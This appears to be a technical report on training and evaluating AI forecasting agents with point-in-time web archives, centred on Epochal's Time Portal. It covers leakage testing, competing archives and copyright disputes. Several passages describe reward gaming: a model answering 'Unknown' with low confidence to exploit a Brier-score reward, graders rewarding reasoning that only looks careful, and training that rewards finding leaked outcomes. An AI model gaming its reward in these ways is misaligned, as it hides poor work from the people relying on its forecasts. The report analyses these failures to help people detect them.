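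To separate search from judgement, the researchers saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and asked each model to forecast from both sets. The trained model's articles improved the scores by about 0.015, and its better judgement of the same articles improved them by about 0.06, roughly four fifths of the total gain. The improvement in search was small but real, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra also forecast slightly better from the trained model's articles.

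Practice at searching might help a model more if the archive is larger, since a news collection leaves out company websites, official statistics and many other sources. *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, an essay that grew out of an Oxford thesis, supports this view. Its author first trained models on summaries prepared in advance, and their scores stopped improving at a level that depended on the length of the summary. The author then gave DeepSeek V3.1 tools limited to past dates, including Wikipedia revisions, a news search and pages from the Wayback Machine. The scores kept improving, and the trained model beat leading closed models on 100 resolved Metaculus questions. But the Wayback Machine can return a capture from after the requested date, and the essay doesn't explain how the tools prevented that.

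An agent trained in an environment with too little evidence can learn to stop searching. Afifi and colleagues passed every search result through a content filter, and during training the agent's searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. The researchers describe this as learning discipline, and the drop may be an improvement if the agent cut pointless searches. But an agent also gains little by searching when its searches often return nothing. If it learned to search less for that reason, it would do the same on the live web, where another search might succeed. Missing pages in Time Portal could have the same effect.

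### Getting more from each question

Clean questions are scarce, so it matters how often a trainer can reuse them. Turtel and colleagues used each question only once, in date order, because repeating questions led to severe overfitting, in which the model began to learn the outcomes themselves. In *Forecasting with RL*, a guide from Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers model training as a service, a second pass did no clear harm but added little. GLM-5.3's reward rose from 0.795 to 0.841 in the first pass over 1,024 questions and reached 0.848 after the second.

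Training works better when the agent forecasts the same outcome from several earlier dates instead of one. The agent has different evidence about the merger on 15 August and 15 September, so it should make a different forecast on each date. *AlphaBet* turned 1,028 training events into 3,965 exercises this way. Training on several dates per event gave a better Brier score (0.626) than training on one (0.668), and the advantage was largest for forecasts more than two weeks before the outcome. Time Portal suits this method because changing the as-of date takes only a new setting. However, four exercises about one merger still contain only one outcome.

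Chandak and colleagues wrote about 52,000 questions from news articles and found that their models kept improving as the training set grew. The questions had free-form answers, such as the name of Ukraine's next prime minister, which required a different reward. With a reward based only on the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a correct guess at low confidence earned very little. Adding a bonus for correct answers reduced the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4%.

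### Rewarding the reasoning instead

Even a known outcome is a crude measure of the quality of a single forecast. Afifi and colleagues publish a test rollout on whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The as-of date was 11 June 2026, but the trained agent searched for Trump's positions in the 2024 campaign and reasoned about what he might do if elected. The filter rejected both pages the agent tried to open. The agent gave a probability of 20%. No meeting took place, so the forecast would have earned a reward of 0.96 in training.

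DeepForecaster's developers checked 150 rollouts on 30 questions and found that those with reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as those without, so they trained their model without using outcomes. Another model, GLM-5.2, reads each stage of the research and grades the searches, the handling of evidence, the reasoning and the probabilities from 0 to 1. A stage with invented facts or a leaked outcome gets −1. A good search can then earn credit even if it precedes a bad forecast, which isn't possible with a single reward for the whole rollout.

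The method needs no resolved questions, so if it works well enough, trainers may have less need for a web archive. The evidence is still thin. On the 126 Polymarket questions, better handling of notes and practice on example rollouts had already lowered the Brier score from 0.221 to 0.162 before the graded training, which lowered it further to 0.147. The graded training produced a larger drop on 229 ForecastBench questions, from 0.192 to 0.151. A second version, which used GRPO, did less well, scoring 0.160 on the Polymarket questions and 0.176 on ForecastBench. A grader can also reward reasoning that merely looks careful, and only outcomes can show whether this has happened. The two kinds of reward could be combined, with outcomes deciding most of the reward and a grader penalizing rollouts that relied on leaks.

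### How AI forecasters compare with people

On live questions, the best AI forecasters are now about as good as professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports Metaculus's latest comparison, published on 1 December, in which a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The gap was 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 93% of the time. Results vary so much from question to question that either team could still be better than the other.

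Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Most bots are much weaker than the leading ones, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

Other findings are consistent with this. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published in August, de Neufville (2026) withdrew an earlier judgement that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but also cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which announced in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. AI systems also finished first and second in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, as AFP reported in October in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

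Much of this progress came without training on past questions. Mantic beat most of the professionals in the Metaculus Cup in autumn 2025 with general-purpose models and a good research system, and wrote in March 2026 that this was still the most successful approach in forecasting tournaments. The Oxford essay's model, which was trained on the replayed web, competed in live Metaculus contests that month. It won a few hundred dollars, so at least some of what it had learned carried over to live questions, but according to the essay it did not match the best systems.

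## Testing whether a replayed forecast matches a live one

If Time Portal works, an agent placed at a past moment should forecast much as it would have at the time. Epochal tested this with 347 questions from the betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi. Agents first answered the questions using the ordinary web, before the outcomes were known. Weeks later, once the outcomes were known, Epochal ran the questions again with three groups of agents. One group used Time Portal set to the moment of the original forecast, one used the present-day web, and one had no web access. 量子位 gives the fullest account of the results.

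| Web access in the second run | Errors | Correlation with the live errors |
|---|---|---|
| Time Portal | Close to the live ones | 0.98 |
| Present-day web | Almost zero | 0.16 |
| None | Clearly larger | 0.49 |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It is 1 if the pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they show no straight-line trend.

Press accounts disagree about which numbers Epochal correlated. Constantin writes that the forecasts correlated at 0.98, while 量子位 and 雷峰网 write that the errors (the gaps between each forecast and the outcome) did. Errors are more likely, because 量子位 describes the test in the most detail and gives the same measure for all three groups. No account names the models, defines the error or gives average scores, so it is unclear whether the replayed forecasts were slightly better or worse than the live ones.

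### What the test can detect

The design is good because it compares each replayed forecast with one that an agent made at the time. Suppose an agent gave an event a 30% chance on the live web and the event happened. If the replay leaks a report of the outcome, the agent might say 98%, nearly eliminating its error on that question. If pages are missing, the agent has to rely more on general knowledge, so its forecasts scatter around the live ones, sometimes nearer the outcome and often further from it. Either fault would normally lower the correlation.

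The correlation was lower for the other two groups, at 0.16 for agents with the present-day web and 0.49 for agents without the web. The 0.16 means less than it seems to, because nearly all of those agents' errors were close to zero, which left little variation to correlate. Errors that small show that the answers were easy to find on the present-day web, so if Time Portal had let through much material from after its date limit, the results would probably have shown it. The 0.49 shows that some of the agreement comes from the model's own knowledge, not the archive.

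Perplexity's published check of Time Machine, its historical search, doesn't include live forecasts for comparison. According to AI in Testing Daily's *Freezing Search, Agent Discovery, and Data Retention* (2026), the notes to a podcast for software testers, agents scored 0.94 on Polymarket questions with the live web and 0.77 with Time Machine. The drop shows that today's web reveals many of the answers, but agents forecasting at the time might not have scored 0.77, because a historical search that returned mostly blank pages would also lower the score.

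Perplexity reports a direct check of the pages, which the accounts of Epochal's test do not. Automated checks found a snapshot date on nearly 99% of the pages and put leakage from after the cutoff below 0.5%. Even at a rate of 0.5%, an agent that searched as much as Chai and colleagues' system would encounter at least one leak on about 21% of questions, if leaks were independent.

### What a correlation misses

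Suppose the live agent gives 20%, 50% and 80% on three questions, and only the third event happens. In one replay, every forecast is ten percentage points higher. In another, leaked information moves every forecast halfway to the outcome, which is 0% for the first two questions and 100% for the third.

| | Live | Ten points higher | Halfway to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event that did not happen | 20% | 30% | 10% |
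| Event that did not happen | 50% | 60% | 25% |
| Event that happened | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Correlation of forecasts with live | | 1 | 0.94 |
| Correlation of errors with live | | 0.92 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The forecasts in the middle column correlate perfectly with the live ones, although each is ten points higher. Correlating the errors reveals this shift, because it raises the error when an event doesn't happen and lowers it when it does. But the errors in the last column also correlate perfectly with the live errors, even though leakage has cut the Brier score by three quarters.

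An even pull towards the outcomes, as in Zhang and Stadie's formula for memory, shrinks every error by the same factor, which doesn't change a correlation. If Epochal's 0.98 is a correlation between errors, it can't rule out such a pull. Comparing the average errors of the replayed and live forecasts could, and Epochal would already have the individual errors needed to calculate them.

Leaks through search are probably less even, because they depend on which pages each agent finds. Uneven leaks lower the correlation, but only slightly if there are few of them. Suppose the live errors average 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the replay matches them exactly except on a few random questions where the agent finds the answer. Three such questions out of 347 would lower the correlation of errors to about 0.99, and seven would lower it to 0.98. Epochal's result is therefore consistent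 with complete leaks on up to about 2% of questions, or more if the leaks fell on questions the agent already had nearly right. Leaks on that scale would hardly change an average score, but training would still reward the search habits that found those answers.

Questions with nearly certain answers can also make the match look better than it is. Suppose 150 forecasts are 2% in both runs and 150 are 98% in both. On the other 47 questions, the two runs give unrelated forecasts spread evenly between 20% and 80%. The forecasts still correlate at 0.98 overall, although the replay fails on every question that required judgement. The problem is smaller for errors, which would correlate at 0.87 if the confident forecasts were all correct. Afifi and colleagues left out such questions, but it isn't clear from the press accounts whether Epochal did.

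Market prices could also have made the forecasts agree. An agent on the live web may have been able to read the current price on Kalshi or Polymarket and keep its forecast close to that price, as models did in Afifi and colleagues' study. If Time Portal returned a capture showing a similar price, both runs would give similar forecasts even where the archive held little else on the question.

The correlation also depends on how Epochal defines error. If it used signed errors, which record whether a forecast was too high or too low, the shared outcomes alone would make the errors correlate. For example, if two agents picked random numbers between 45% and 55% on questions where half the events happen, their forecasts would be unrelated, but their signed errors would correlate above 0.99 because nearly all the variation would come from the outcomes. The 0.49 correlation for agents without the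 web suggests that Epochal's figure doesn't have this problem, since signed errors would probably have produced a higher correlation for that group.

Even a genuine 0.98 leaves room for differences. If two sets of numbers have the same average and the same standard deviation $s$, and their correlation is $r$, the typical gap between paired numbers (the root mean square) is

$$s\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

With $s = 0.25$ and $r = 0.98$, the gap is five percentage points. Language models vary from run to run, so two runs of the same agent on the live web could differ by as much. According to press descriptions, Epochal's published comparison includes only one live run, so it doesn't measure how much live runs differ from each other.

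### Why recent questions are the easiest case

The test questions were only weeks old at the replay, so they probably date from autumn 2026, when Epochal's own crawler could collect pages as they appeared and record the right times. Captures from 1998 are sparser and of unknown origin. Passing a test for October 2026 is therefore weak evidence that Time Portal's pages from 1998 have the right dates, or that there are enough of them.

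The questions also had to resolve within weeks. News articles often provide enough information to forecast such questions, and Time Portal's captures are most frequent for busy news sites. A question about a company's plans for the next two years may depend on its website, its job advertisements or a government register, which a crawler may visit far less often.

Nobody can run Epochal's test for 2008, because no AI agents made forecasts then to compare with. The test also uses only questions whose outcomes are too recent for the model to know, so the result can't show how agents behave when they remember the outcome, as they would for the financial crisis.

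### A fuller test

A developer could improve on Epochal's design at modest cost by taking questions from a list fixed in advance, with prices between 10% and 90%, and giving the agent no access to the price in any run. The model must also stay the same throughout. An AI company may update a model without changing its name, so an open-weight model, which the developer can store, is the safest choice.

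Each question then needs at least two live runs, started at the same time, to measure how much the agent varies when it has the same web. If two live forecasts have a mean squared difference of $D_{\text{live}}$, and a live and a replayed forecast have one of $D_{\text{replay}}$, the typical extra difference that the replay causes is

$$\sqrt{D_{\text{replay}} - D_{\text{live}}}.$$

Suppose the typical difference is 6 points between two live runs and 7.5 points between a live run and a replay. If the agent is equally variable in both settings, the replay adds $\sqrt{7.5^2 - 6^2} = 4.5$ points.

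Replaying every question twice would help distinguish the effects of missing pages from those of leaks. The developer runs the first replay a day or two after the live forecast, before anyone knows the outcome, so differences from the live run mostly reflect missing or outdated captures. The second replay uses the same as-of date but takes place after the outcome is public. If its forecasts are closer to the outcomes than those of the first replay, information has probably leaked.

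To measure that movement, let $f_i$ be the earlier forecast on question $i$, $g_i$ the later one and $o_i$ the outcome, again 1 or 0. The average shift towards the outcome is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(2o_i - 1)(g_i - f_i).$$

The first bracket is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't, so $S$ is positive when the later forecasts are closer to the truth. Random variation should average out to about zero. The same formula can compare a live run with a replay, but two faults could cancel out and leave the average near zero. For example, if leaks move 5% of forecasts 40 points towards the outcome, and missing pages move the other 95% about 2 points away from it, $S$ is close to zero. The developer should therefore also look at the individual questions with the largest shifts.

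The test should also compare the Brier scores of the live and replayed forecasts. FutureSearch considers a lasting difference of 0.01 between two forecasting systems substantial, so a replay that improves scores by 0.01 could make a system look substantially better than it is. FutureSearch compares forecasters with a paired bootstrap, which suits this test too. A program draws questions at random, allowing repeats, until it has a new set the same size as the original, and keeps each question's live and replayed scores together. It calculates the average difference between them, then repeats this thousands of times to measure how much that average varies.

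Because the forecasts are paired, a few hundred questions are enough. If the live and replayed forecasts typically differ by five points, the 95% interval for 347 independent questions would be the measured difference plus or minus about 0.004, so Epochal could probably detect a bias of 0.01 with the data it already has.

Comparing the pages is a more direct check than comparing the forecasts. The developer saves the address and text of every page the agents open in the live runs, then requests the same addresses through Time Portal at the same as-of date. Each request returns the same text, an older version, a later version or nothing. Counting these results by type of site would show whether, for example, news articles match but company pages are months old. The agents may open pages in the replay that they never opened live, so the developer still needs to audit the replay logs for signs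 of later information.

For earlier decades, the developer can use a program instead of an agent, since a program has no memory of the events to distort the result, and can choose sudden events whose timing is certain. On 15 January 2009, for instance, an airliner landed on the Hudson River in New York in mid-afternoon. The program searches for the landing as of noon that day, when any report would be a leak, and as of two days later, when a lack of reports would mean that pages are missing. Repeating this for several hundred events in each period would give leak and coverage rates by year. If 300 independent searches find no leaks, the true leak rate is probably below 1%, while 30 clean searches only suggest that it is below 10%.

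According to FutureSearch, a forecast by the newest models at maximum effort costs more than $3. Two live runs and two replays of 347 questions would therefore cost over $4,000, not including any charge for Time Portal. A cheaper model would be good enough to check coverage, but it may miss leaks that a model that searches more persistently would find.

No one outside Epochal appears to have published a test of this kind. Questions forecast live since Time Portal came out have had less than two weeks to resolve. Anyone who saved an agent's live forecasts from earlier in the year, with their exact times, and can still run the same model could replay them now. Forecasts from the spring would be especially useful because they would test a period before Epochal began building Time Portal.

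## Choosing an archive: coverage, access and rights to the pages

Time Portal has several competitors. Perplexity, General Reasoning and Keenable, a smaller search company, all let agents search the web with a date limit. The non-profits Internet Archive and Common Crawl provide much older captures for free, but developers have to search them and check the dates themselves.

Perplexity and Keenable each call their product Time Machine. General Reasoning's product, BackSearch, covers news articles and the reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

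| Archive | Dates covered | Size | Full-text search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Portal | 1996 to 2026 | Over 1 trillion pages | Yes |
| Perplexity's Time Machine | Up to 365 days back at launch | Unknown | Yes |
| BackSearch | News from 2026 at launch, plus SEC filings | Unknown | Yes |
| Keenable's Time Machine | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Wayback Machine | 1996 to the present | About 1 trillion captures | No |
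| Common Crawl | 2008 to the present | 2 to 3 billion pages in a typical crawl | No |

The sizes of Perplexity's and Keenable's archives are unknown, but their ordinary indexes give a rough upper estimate. Perplexity's index covers more than 200 billion addresses, according to *Perplexity is redefining search APIs for the age of AI*, and Keenable reports more than 100 billion documents in its own. Either company may hold old versions of only a small part of its index.

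The totals are hard to compare because the archives count differently. The Internet Archive, which announced its trillionth page in October 2025, counts every capture, so a newspaper's front page adds to the total each time a crawler stores it. Epochal merges copies and skips trivial changes, so a trillion of its pages could contain more distinct text than a trillion of the Internet Archive's. A better test is to take a few hundred addresses that agents opened while forecasting live questions and check which archives return a version from shortly before each forecast.

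The Wayback Machine records the time of each capture to the second, as Free API Explorer's *Wayback Machine* notes, and Epochal advertises timing to the minute on busy sites. This precision doesn't help an agent if the last capture of the page it needs is two months old.

Only Time Portal comes with a sandbox whose clock and software match the as-of date. General Reasoning's customers choose their own sandbox provider and would have to set the clock and block the live internet themselves. An agent that only searches and reads doesn't need a sandbox, and leaving out the command line removes the leaks it could cause.

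Prices are easiest to compare by number of requests. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*, a paper on FutureSearch's agents, reports that a typical forecast takes 10 to 20 tool calls, in which the agent looks at 50 to 300 search snippets and reads 5 to 20 pages in full. Keenable gives developers 100,000 free requests a month. If that allowance covers Time Machine and each tool call is one request, it is enough for 5,000 to 10,000 forecasts a month. A training run of 17,000 rollouts, like the one by Afifi and colleagues, would need 170,000 to 340,000 requests at the same rate.

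BackSearch has no subscription and charges a prepaid balance for each successful search or page, according to *General Reasoning*, AI Engineer's profile of the company. This pricing suits an agent whose searches often find nothing. Time Portal has a limited free version.

### Ranking by the old text

A search service can return an old copy of a page but rank it by the page's current text. Suppose a car maker's page described a new model in March and announced its recall in June. If an agent placed in April searches for "recall" and the engine matches the search against the current text, that page comes first, even though the March copy the agent opens doesn't mention a recall. The ranking could therefore lead the agent to suspect a recall that hasn't been announced yet.

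Perplexity's Time Machine avoids this by choosing a stored copy of the page that fits the cutoff date and ranking the page by that copy's text. In the example, the March page would no longer match the search. The training data of the model that scores relevance may still include the recall, as in Time Portal's vector search.

Keenable goes further, claiming to rewind both the collection of pages and the ranking to the chosen time. If the ranking used only links, models and word counts from that time, it would also prevent the bias that Paleka and colleagues suspected in Google's results for "wuhan". Keenable doesn't explain in its release notes how the rewinding works. A developer can test the claim by picking twenty companies that had a sudden scandal in 2026, searching for each company's industry as of a month before its scandal, and checking whether those companies rank higher than others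 of similar size.

### Asking for a page by date

Developers who already know a page's address can get old versions without any of the new services. One way is to use the Memento standard, which researchers proposed in 2009. The Memento Project describes it as adding a time dimension to HTTP, the rules by which browsers and websites exchange pages. HTTP already lets a browser request a page in a particular language, and Memento extends the same mechanism to dates.

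Most public web archives support Memento, a protocol for requesting past versions of a page, so the same program can try the Internet Archive first and then a national library. The program sends the page's address with the date it wants in a header. The archive redirects the program to a stored version and gives that version's capture time in a reply header. The program can also request a list of every version of the page the archive holds.

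The archive uses its own criteria to select the version that best fits the requested date. That version may be a later one, so the program has to check the capture time in the reply. It is safer to get the full list of versions and take the last one from before the as-of date, which gives the same result as Time Portal's rule. The Wayback Machine's index also provides such a list, free and without registration.

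A page from the Wayback Machine can still contain parts newer than its main text. The archive stores images, scripts and embedded tables separately, each with its own capture time. When a browser opens an article from 15 October, the archive may insert a chart it stored in December. The developer should therefore give the agent only the text of the main file, or check the capture time of every part.

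The lack of full-text search is a bigger obstacle. An agent that doesn't know which page it needs can't use a list of addresses, and finding sources is much of a forecaster's work. Some archives offer text search, including Portugal's national web archive, Arquivo.pt. However, *Evaluating web archive search systems*, an older paper, describes the poor quality of the results as a major hurdle.

Common Crawl also leaves the search to its users. It publishes a new crawl roughly every month as very large files. *TiC-LM*, a study of how to keep language models up to date, used 114 of these crawls. A team with enough storage and computing power can download the files and build its own search engine, with full control over the dates and the ranking. A page may be missing from many of the monthly crawls, so they work badly for questions that depend on last week's news. Common Crawl's separate news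 collection, which began in 2016, is better for those questions.

### Whether Time Portal was the first

Parts of Time Portal existed before it, though Epochal calls it the first true point-in-time environment. By 2007, researchers had designed text search for web archives that accepted a date in the query, and Memento followed two years later. In 2025 Xian and colleagues gave agents a search tool with an adjustable end date, and FutureSearch released a forecasting test in which agents could search only pages saved in advance. BackSearch was available as a preview by late August 2026, three months before Time Portal. Keenable's Time Machine may also predate Time Portal, but its release notes are undated.

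Epochal's claim is reasonable if "true" means combining full-text search over thirty years with a sandbox set to the same date, which no earlier product seems to have done. Nobody outside Epochal can confirm the claim for the older decades if "true" means that every page is correctly dated. BackSearch and FutureSearch's test are also point-in-time environments, though they cover far less.

### Freezing the pages for each question

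A developer can also save the relevant pages when a question opens and later let agents search only those pages. FutureSearch did this for its test, *Bench to the Future* (2025). It saved tens of thousands of web pages for each of several hundred questions and found that forecasts using them were comparable to those using the live web. The test has since grown. FutureSearch says one full run with the newest models at maximum effort costs more than $6,000, or more than $3 per forecast, which suggests that a run includes about 2,000 forecasts.

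A set of that size can distinguish between forecasters that perform similarly. FutureSearch reports that its system beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.010 on this set, with an uncertainty interval far from zero.

The frozen set has to be much larger than what one agent reads, because two agents that each open 20 pages may choose entirely different ones, and next year's agent may search in new ways. The text still fits on an ordinary hard drive. With 30,000 pages per question and about 10 kilobytes of text per page, 2,000 questions take up 600 gigabytes.

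Some evidence from a neighbouring field counts against Chai and colleagues' objection that a fixed collection is less realistic. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained agents to answer research questions using a local collection of web pages, including pages added because an agent was likely to search for them. When tested on the live web, these agents were 38.2% accurate, up from 27.5% before training. Agents trained on the live web were 35.4% accurate.

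The local collection was also much faster and cheaper. Waiting for search results took 0.8 seconds per rollout instead of 186, and search fees fell from $4,548 to $17.52. But Chen and colleagues wrote their questions from the collection itself, so it was certain to contain the evidence. When an agent researches a forecasting question, a frozen collection may lack the one local report it needs.

The main limitation is that the developer has to start collecting pages before the outcome is known. Someone who starts later will tend to save the pages that turned out to be relevant, and many pages will have changed by then. Frozen questions also become less useful over time, because each new model has a later training cutoff. A set saved in spring 2026 will be of little use for a model trained on text up to 2027, so the developer has to keep collecting.

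### Rights to the pages

Constantin reports that Epochal has not disclosed where its pages came from or whether they are licensed. Some of the 1990s pages may have come from the Internet Archive, because very few other organisations saved web pages on a large scale before Common Crawl began in 2008, but that is a guess.

Copyright questions can arise at every stage. A crawler copies a page, the archive stores it, the service sends the text to a customer's agent, and the customer may train a model on what the agent read. In the United States, each of these steps may be lawful as fair use, an exception to copyright. Courts decide case by case, considering among other things whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it takes sales from the original.

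US courts have reached different results on copying works and giving others access to the copies. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a federal judge in Nevada allowed Google to show stored copies of web pages next to its search results. The author who sued could have opted out by adding a short instruction to his pages' code, but chose not to. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), an appeals court ruled that the Internet Archive could not lend scanned books free without the publishers' permission, because the loans competed with the publishers' own sales. A service like Time Portal looks more like Google's stored copies if website owners can opt out, but more like the book lending if it provides whole articles that a newspaper sells.

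A developer's legal liability for training data can depend on where the copies came from. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California ruled that training a language model on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over those copies. Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, another judge of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour, but warned that such training would often be unlawful if the models' output flooded the market with competing works. Neither decision binds other courts, and neither involved an archive of web pages.

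The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the owner has reserved that right, for example through a machine-readable notice. They may keep the copies for as long as the analysis requires, but this rule does not permit an archive service to pass the pages on to its customers.

The developer shares some of this risk. Checking an agent for leaks requires the full text of everything it read, so a careful developer ends up with a private collection of other people's articles. Before signing a contract, the developer should ask where the pages came from, whether the crawler respects opt-outs, who pays if a publisher sues, and what happens to an evaluation if the archive has to delete pages.

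### Publishers that block archives

Many news publishers now block the Internet Archive's crawler. *Help save Internet Archive's Wayback Machine by signing this petition* (Sandlin, 2026) cites an April count by *Forbes* of 23 major news sites that block it, and names *The New York Times*, *USA Today* and *The Atlantic* among the publishers that do. *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (Techdirt, 2026) reports that Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers journalism, found more than 340 local news sites across the United States that limit the archive's access. It adds that many of these sites belong to five of the country's seven largest local news publishers, including USA Today Co. and McClatchy. The two counts may overlap.

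The publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive instead of paying for them. A newspaper gains little by blocking an AI company's crawler if the company can get the same text free from the archive. Tori Noble, who argues on Techdirt for open crawling, concedes that many of the publishers' worries are understandable. AI crawlers can slow a website down or take it offline, and AI may reduce the advertising and licensing income that pays for reporting.

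Archivists answer that the blocks destroy a public record without solving the publishers' problem. Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won’t Stop AI* (2026) compares them to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies. The Internet Archive has preserved newspapers since the mid-1990s, and once a page changes, nobody can capture the earlier version. Noble adds that journalists and researchers depend on automated access, for example to find security flaws or investigate discrimination.

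The archivists are right about what is lost, but an open archive does weaken publishers' position when they negotiate with AI companies. An archive might satisfy both groups by capturing articles immediately but releasing them only after a year or two, when most of their news value has gone. That would preserve the record, but it wouldn't help anyone train a forecaster, because the most useful pages for that are from the last few months.

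The blocks also hurt forecasting because they mostly affect recent news. The Wayback Machine's coverage of news from 2015 is largely unaffected, but current models have already been trained on how those events turned out. The questions whose outcomes are not in their training data are from 2026, when the gaps are growing. Local news is often the only source on a county election or a factory closure, so an agent relying on the Wayback Machine will be weakest on the obscure questions that models are least likely to have memorized.

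Epochal's own crawler may still reach sites that block the Internet Archive, since publishers can block crawlers by name and may not yet know about Epochal's. This advantage probably won't last, because publishers that block the Internet Archive over concern that AI companies might use it have even more reason to block a company that sells its archive to AI developers.

### Matching an archive to a job

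A thirty-year archive has little advantage for training on recent questions, because the usable questions all come from after the model's cutoff. For a model with a cutoff of 1 March 2026, Perplexity's 365 days cover the whole period after the cutoff, and BackSearch's 2026 news may too. Perplexity has also published evidence that its historical search gives a useful training signal. Time Portal is the better choice if the agent needs to run programs or look up how similar events turned out in earlier decades. A team planning hundreds of thousands of searches should consider a local collection, given the savings Chen and colleagues found.

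A frozen set of pages is best for repeatable comparisons of models over time, because nobody else can change it. A hosted archive can change between two tests, for example if a publisher has its pages removed. If Perplexity's limit moves forward with the calendar, a question dated January 2026 would also become unusable in January 2027. A sensible compromise is to find pages through a hosted archive and keep a copy of everything it returns, if the contract allows that.

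The figures for a financial backtest should come from a database built for backtesting, not from web pages. LSEG's *Backtest your portfolio performance*, a sales page from the London Stock Exchange Group, describes a dataset that keeps every figure a company reported and records when it reached the market. The common alternative is to assume that accounts appear a fixed number of days after each quarter ends. If a tester assumes 60 days, results published after 75 days leak into the backtest 15 days early, and results published after 30 days enter it 30 days late.

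FutureSearch points out that a conventional trading strategy can be tested with little more than share prices and price-to-earnings ratios. Testing an AI investor that reads about companies also requires the pages it reads. SEC filings are the safest of these. The SEC stamps each filing with the time it arrived, and a company that corrects a report files an amendment and leaves the original in place. BackSearch makes these filings searchable, and anyone can download them free from the SEC. Even with filings, the test period has to come after the model's training cutoff.

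The Wayback Machine remains the natural first choice for historical research. Its pages have permanent addresses that readers can check, and its capture times are public. Time Portal's full-text search could find sources whose addresses nobody knows, which the Wayback Machine can't do. Until Epochal explains where its old pages came from, a historian who finds a page there should look for it in a public archive and cite that copy.
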